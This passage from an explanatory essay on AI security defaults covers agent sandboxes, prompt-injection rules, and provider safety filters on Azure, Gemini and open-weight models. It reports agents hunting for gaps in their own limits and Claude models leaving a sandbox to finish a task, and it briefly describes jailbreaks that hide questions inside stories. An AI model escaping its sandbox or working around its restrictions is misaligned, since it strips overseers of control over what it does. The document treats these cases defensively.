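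The rule is much easier to apply than CaMeL because a developer can check it against a list of the agent's tools. A platform could make the rule its default by refusing to start an unsupervised session with all three properties. Meta suggests a similar approach, in which tools declare their properties so that software can apply the rule automatically. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper on a related idea, constraining agents so that they can't solve arbitrary tasks.

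But many useful agents need all three. A coding agent may read public web pages, work on private code and upload its changes. Supervising such an agent often means showing the user an approval prompt, which Meta concedes the user may confirm blindly. The rule also deals only with the worst results of prompt injection, so an agent that follows it can still delete the wrong file by mistake.

### When the agent looks for a way around

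Google can tolerate the loophole in its safe types because few programmers have a reason to use it. But an agent may try many commands in an hour, and when one fails it looks for another way to finish the task. That persistence makes it useful, but may also lead it to search for gaps in its own limits, even without an attacker or a harmful goal.

According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The company has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to complete a task. A sandbox that contained an older model may therefore fail to contain a newer one, so developers need to test it again with each release.

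Who can grant an exception also matters. At Google, a programmer who needs an unsafe function has to persuade a security expert. When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a command, the agent can ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. The user decides in manual mode, and the classifier decides in auto mode. If the user has already written a rule allowing that command, it reruns without a prompt. The fixed limit then depends on the tired users and imperfect classifiers it was supposed to rely on less. A strict mode removes this option for blocked commands, but users have to turn it on.

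An agent should also be unable to edit its own limits. Codex makes its settings folder inside the project read-only, and Claude Code ignores any project file that would turn off the sandbox's file limits. The software that enforces the limits can also have flaws. Anthropic found that long-established isolation tools held up well, while a proxy it had written itself failed. The proxy checked only where data was going, and Anthropic now advises treating every function available at a permitted address as something an attacker could use.

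## Safety filters on AI models: who gets them without asking

A sandbox limits what an agent can do, but many AI products only answer questions, and the answer itself may be harmful. A safety filter is a classifier that checks a model's input or output and blocks text it rates as harmful. Companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests, so a filter is a second layer of protection.

Suppose Ana adds a chat assistant to her booking site. She picks a model, writes a few instructions and leaves every other setting at its default. Whether her customers get a safety filter depends on where the model came from.

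### Microsoft's Azure: filters on

On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, filters check both the customer's message and the model's reply for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Microsoft rates text as safe, low, medium or high severity, and by default blocks anything rated medium or high. A customer who types "I hate you! You are so stupid" still gets an answer, because Microsoft rates that message as low in its examples. Azure also checks by default for copyrighted text and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules.

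Ana can weaken the four main filters without asking anyone, but she can't remove them. Under Microsoft's rules as of June 2026, every customer may change the thresholds, for example to block only high-severity text. Customers need approval to turn a filter partly or fully off, and only those with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, a business that was not already a managed customer could not become one in December 2025. But any customer can switch off the jailbreak check.

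Microsoft's check for prompt injection hidden in documents was off by default in December 2025. It works only if the developer marks which parts of the input are documents, which may be why Microsoft left it off.

Developers who change the settings can weaken the filter by mistake. By the definitions in Microsoft's overview, a "low" threshold is the most restrictive, because it blocks low-severity text and everything worse. Yet the same overview labels "low" least restrictive and "high" most restrictive. Microsoft's setup guide similarly advises developers to start restrictive by choosing higher thresholds, which would weaken the filter. Ana avoids this mistake because she keeps the default settings.

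### Google's Gemini: filters off

If Ana builds on Gemini instead, the adjustable filters are off by default. Google's *Safety settings* listed this default in October 2026 for Gemini 2.5 and all later models. She can turn on filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and jailbreaks with a few lines of code. *Safety and content filters* lists the same default for Google's cloud platform, although a code sample on that page still labels medium blocking as the default.

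Ana can't turn off some of the blocking. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes permanent protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Another permanent filter blocks replies that might expose sensitive personal data, such as bank account numbers.

For everything else, Ana relies on Gemini's training. Google attributes the default to "the model's inherent safety", but also warns that its models can still produce harmful responses, especially when someone explicitly asks for them. It gave a different reason in September 2024, when it stopped applying the filters by default to a new set of models. Google wanted developers to choose the configuration that suited their own use, according to *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*. Willison called this "a welcome change".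 The change suits a developer who has thought about moderation, but Ana may not know she has a choice.

Because the filter is off by default, Google also returns no safety ratings, so Ana can't see how many replies it would have blocked. Another setting returns the ratings without blocking anything, but Google does not offer it to every customer on its cloud platform. That setting would arguably make a better default, because developers could judge whether they need a filter without having legitimate requests refused.

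### Open-weight models: filters not included

Ana could also download an open-weight model, whose files anyone can run on their own computer. OpenAI released two in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company trained them to refuse harmful requests and filtered hazardous material, especially about biosecurity, out of their training data. But the download does not include the protections OpenAI runs around the models on its own service. The company tells developers they will sometimes need extra safeguards to match those.

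OpenAI offers one such safeguard, a classifier called gpt-oss-safeguard, as a separate download. To use it, Ana would have to run a second model, give it a written policy and pass messages to it. OpenAI leaves developers to decide "how, if at all," to use the classifier's conclusions, and recommends it when speed matters less than the quality of the decision. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. These save developers some writing, but developers still have to find and install them. The Chinese company DeepSeek also leaves this work to developers. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reports that the company advised those using open models to add comparable safety measures.

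Someone who wants harmful answers can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, and OpenAI can't then fix the model or withdraw access. Before the release, OpenAI therefore retrained the larger model itself to test how dangerous it could become. It concluded that even the retrained version did not reach its "High" risk threshold in biology and chemistry or in cyber-security. The result is reassuring about that 2025 model, but open models have become more capable since.

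| | Azure | Gemini | gpt-oss on Ana's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the information | December 2025 and June 2026 | October 2026 | August 2025 |
| Adjustable filters if Ana changes nothing | On, blocking medium and high severity | Off | None |
| Blocking that Ana can't turn off herself | High-severity text in four categories | Severe harms and sensitive personal data | None |
| Protection inside the model | Training, which varies by model | Training | Training, which a skilled user can undo |

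### Delay and false blocks

Microsoft estimates that a filter adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds each time it scans text. In a chat, filters scan the customer's message and the model's reply, so Ana's customers would wait an extra 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. If an agent makes ten tool calls and filters also scan every call and result, the total rises to 22 scans, which add up to 2.2 seconds. Microsoft advises services with heavy traffic to start with only the essential checks.

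False blocks are a bigger problem. *PGuard* (2026) reports how often PGuard, a filter that developers can add to a model, blocks ordinary traffic. Versions of the filter blocked between 3.7% and 5.1% of harmless text queries on average, while two versions of a competing filter blocked more. PGuard's rate was below 1% for queries that included images.

A filter with a 4% false positive rate would turn away 40 of every 1,000 honest customers who wrote to Ana's assistant. If one message in 1,000 were harmful and the filter caught it, about 40 of its 41 blocks would be mistakes. Ana would hear from annoyed customers long before she saw any benefit, much like the administrator who gets complaints about locked folders.

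A low false-block rate can be misleading too. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested filters on two sets of safe requests related to the rules of two US lawyers' associations. Microsoft's filter blocked none of them, Amazon's blocked 4% to 7%, and Meta's Llama Guard 4 blocked 59% in one set. But Microsoft's four main categories do not cover legal misconduct, so its filter may have blocked nothing because it doesn't check for that kind of content. Google's small ShieldGemma filter also blocked none in one set, but *TRACE* (2026) found that the ShieldGemma family blocked a lot of safe content in a different test. A developer therefore can't assume that a filter's error rate on someone else's requests will apply to their own.

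Safety filters can perform far worse on unusual text. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides questions inside stories, the provider's filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1, although the model scored at least 0.91 on the 14 that got through. No filter blocked any attempts with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, so this may have changed.

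A false block can also lead developers to turn off an unrelated protection. On Microsoft's support forum, Din (2026) told a developer that models may refuse business or medical requests because of a built-in layer that customers can't adjust, but still suggested first turning off the checks for jailbreaks and prompt injection. This is one user's advice, so it doesn't show how often developers turn these checks off.

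### Who is responsible for the finished product

Microsoft lets customers adjust its filters because their needs differ. Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users* gives the example of a gaming platform, which will probably accept more violent language than a classroom. Customers are responsible for ensuring that their applications follow Microsoft's code of conduct. Google likewise expects developers to test their models so that they can deploy them safely, and OpenAI says in its model card that others will make their own safety decisions about systems built on gpt-oss.

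Ana knows things the provider can't, such as whether children use her site. But she is unlikely to know how often a model gives dangerous advice, and she has no team to test it. The provider is better placed to choose a reasonable starting point, even if Ana remains responsible for the result.

### What the companies have not published

Neither Microsoft's nor Google's documentation reports what share of developers change the filter settings or how often the filters block harmless content in real use. No public data seem to show whether applications built on Azure give fewer harmful answers than those built on Gemini. Research on other defaults suggests that many developers keep the settings they are given. If so, Google's 2024 change removed a filter from many applications whose developers never chose to remove it. Google could compare the rates of harmful replies before and after the change,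 though it would have to account for improvements in the models.

The closest public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which tested its models with and without an outside filter. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the filter reduced unsafe answers from about 15% to 5% for DeepSeek-V3 and from more than 20% to about 10% for R1. With the filter, the models rejected around a quarter of the questions, though some of those rejections were presumably right because the questions came from a safety test.

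The same test offers some support for Google's reliance on training. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also gave unsafe answers about 10% of the time, but it had the lowest rejection rate of the models compared. A well-trained model may be as safe as a weaker model with a filter, while refusing less often. All these models are old and the results come from test questions, so we can't tell from them how safe Ana's assistant would be today.

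### Lockdown Mode and the case for leaving it optional

Some protections restrict a product so much that its maker leaves them off by default. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. The mode limits ChatGPT to browsing saved copies of web pages. It also turns off or limits agent mode, file downloads, live connections to other services and several other features. A planted instruction might still mislead the model, but these fixed limits, like those of a sandbox, would leave it fewer ways to send private data to an attacker.

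OpenAI describes the mode as "not necessary for most users" and recommends it for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. There is a good case for keeping it optional, because turning it on by default would take useful features away from everyone to stop attacks that probably threaten a small minority. Many people would turn it off, and some might then be quicker to turn off the next protection.

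But people at high risk do not always know it. An accountant who connects ChatGPT to a folder of clients' tax records may be as attractive a target as an executive, and may never open the security settings. Most Google users left two-step sign-in off while it was optional. Workplaces can partly solve this by having an administrator turn on Lockdown Mode for the staff who need it. For personal accounts, OpenAI could offer the mode when someone connects sensitive files, as many sites offer a passkey just after sign-in.

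OpenAI also puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features, such as network access in Codex, and plans to remove each label once the feature's safeguards are good enough. Like the old browser padlock, a label protects only people who notice and understand it. But this one appears when someone is about to turn on a risky feature, so people should see it rarely enough that they still read it.

Chrome's HTTPS setting was optional for years and became the default when it would rarely interrupt anyone. Lockdown Mode could likewise become the default only if OpenAI found safe ways to provide most of the features that the mode now turns off.

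### Why filters can't spread the way HTTPS did

An encrypted page shows visitors the same content as an unencrypted one, so hosting companies could turn on HTTPS without deciding what their customers' pages should contain. A safety filter has to classify each message, and it will get some wrong. Raising its threshold lets through more harmful text, and lowering it blocks more honest customers. A provider can't choose one setting that suits both a horror game and a primary school.

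Chrome can also check from outside whether a site uses HTTPS, but a customer's browser can't detect whether Ana's server runs a filter, or whether she has set it to block only the worst text. App stores would have the same difficulty if they tried to require a filter.

A model provider can require filters only within its own service. Unlike site owners, who have to accept the browser makers' rules, developers can choose their model. If Microsoft refuses to turn off a filter, a developer can move to Gemini, where most filters are already off, or download an open-weight model and run it without filters.

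Companies that host models are the closest counterpart to the web hosting companies that spread HTTPS. Microsoft already applies default filters to many models in its catalogue when customers rent them through its serverless service, though some types are exempt. Other hosts could do the same for the open-weight models they rent out. Someone like Ana, who would rather rent a model than run one herself, would then get a filter without asking, but a person who downloads a model to misuse it would not.

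A law could require filters more widely, as some laws now require safer factory settings on cameras. But a filter is much harder to inspect than a factory password, because inspectors would first have to agree on which messages it should block and how many mistakes to allow.
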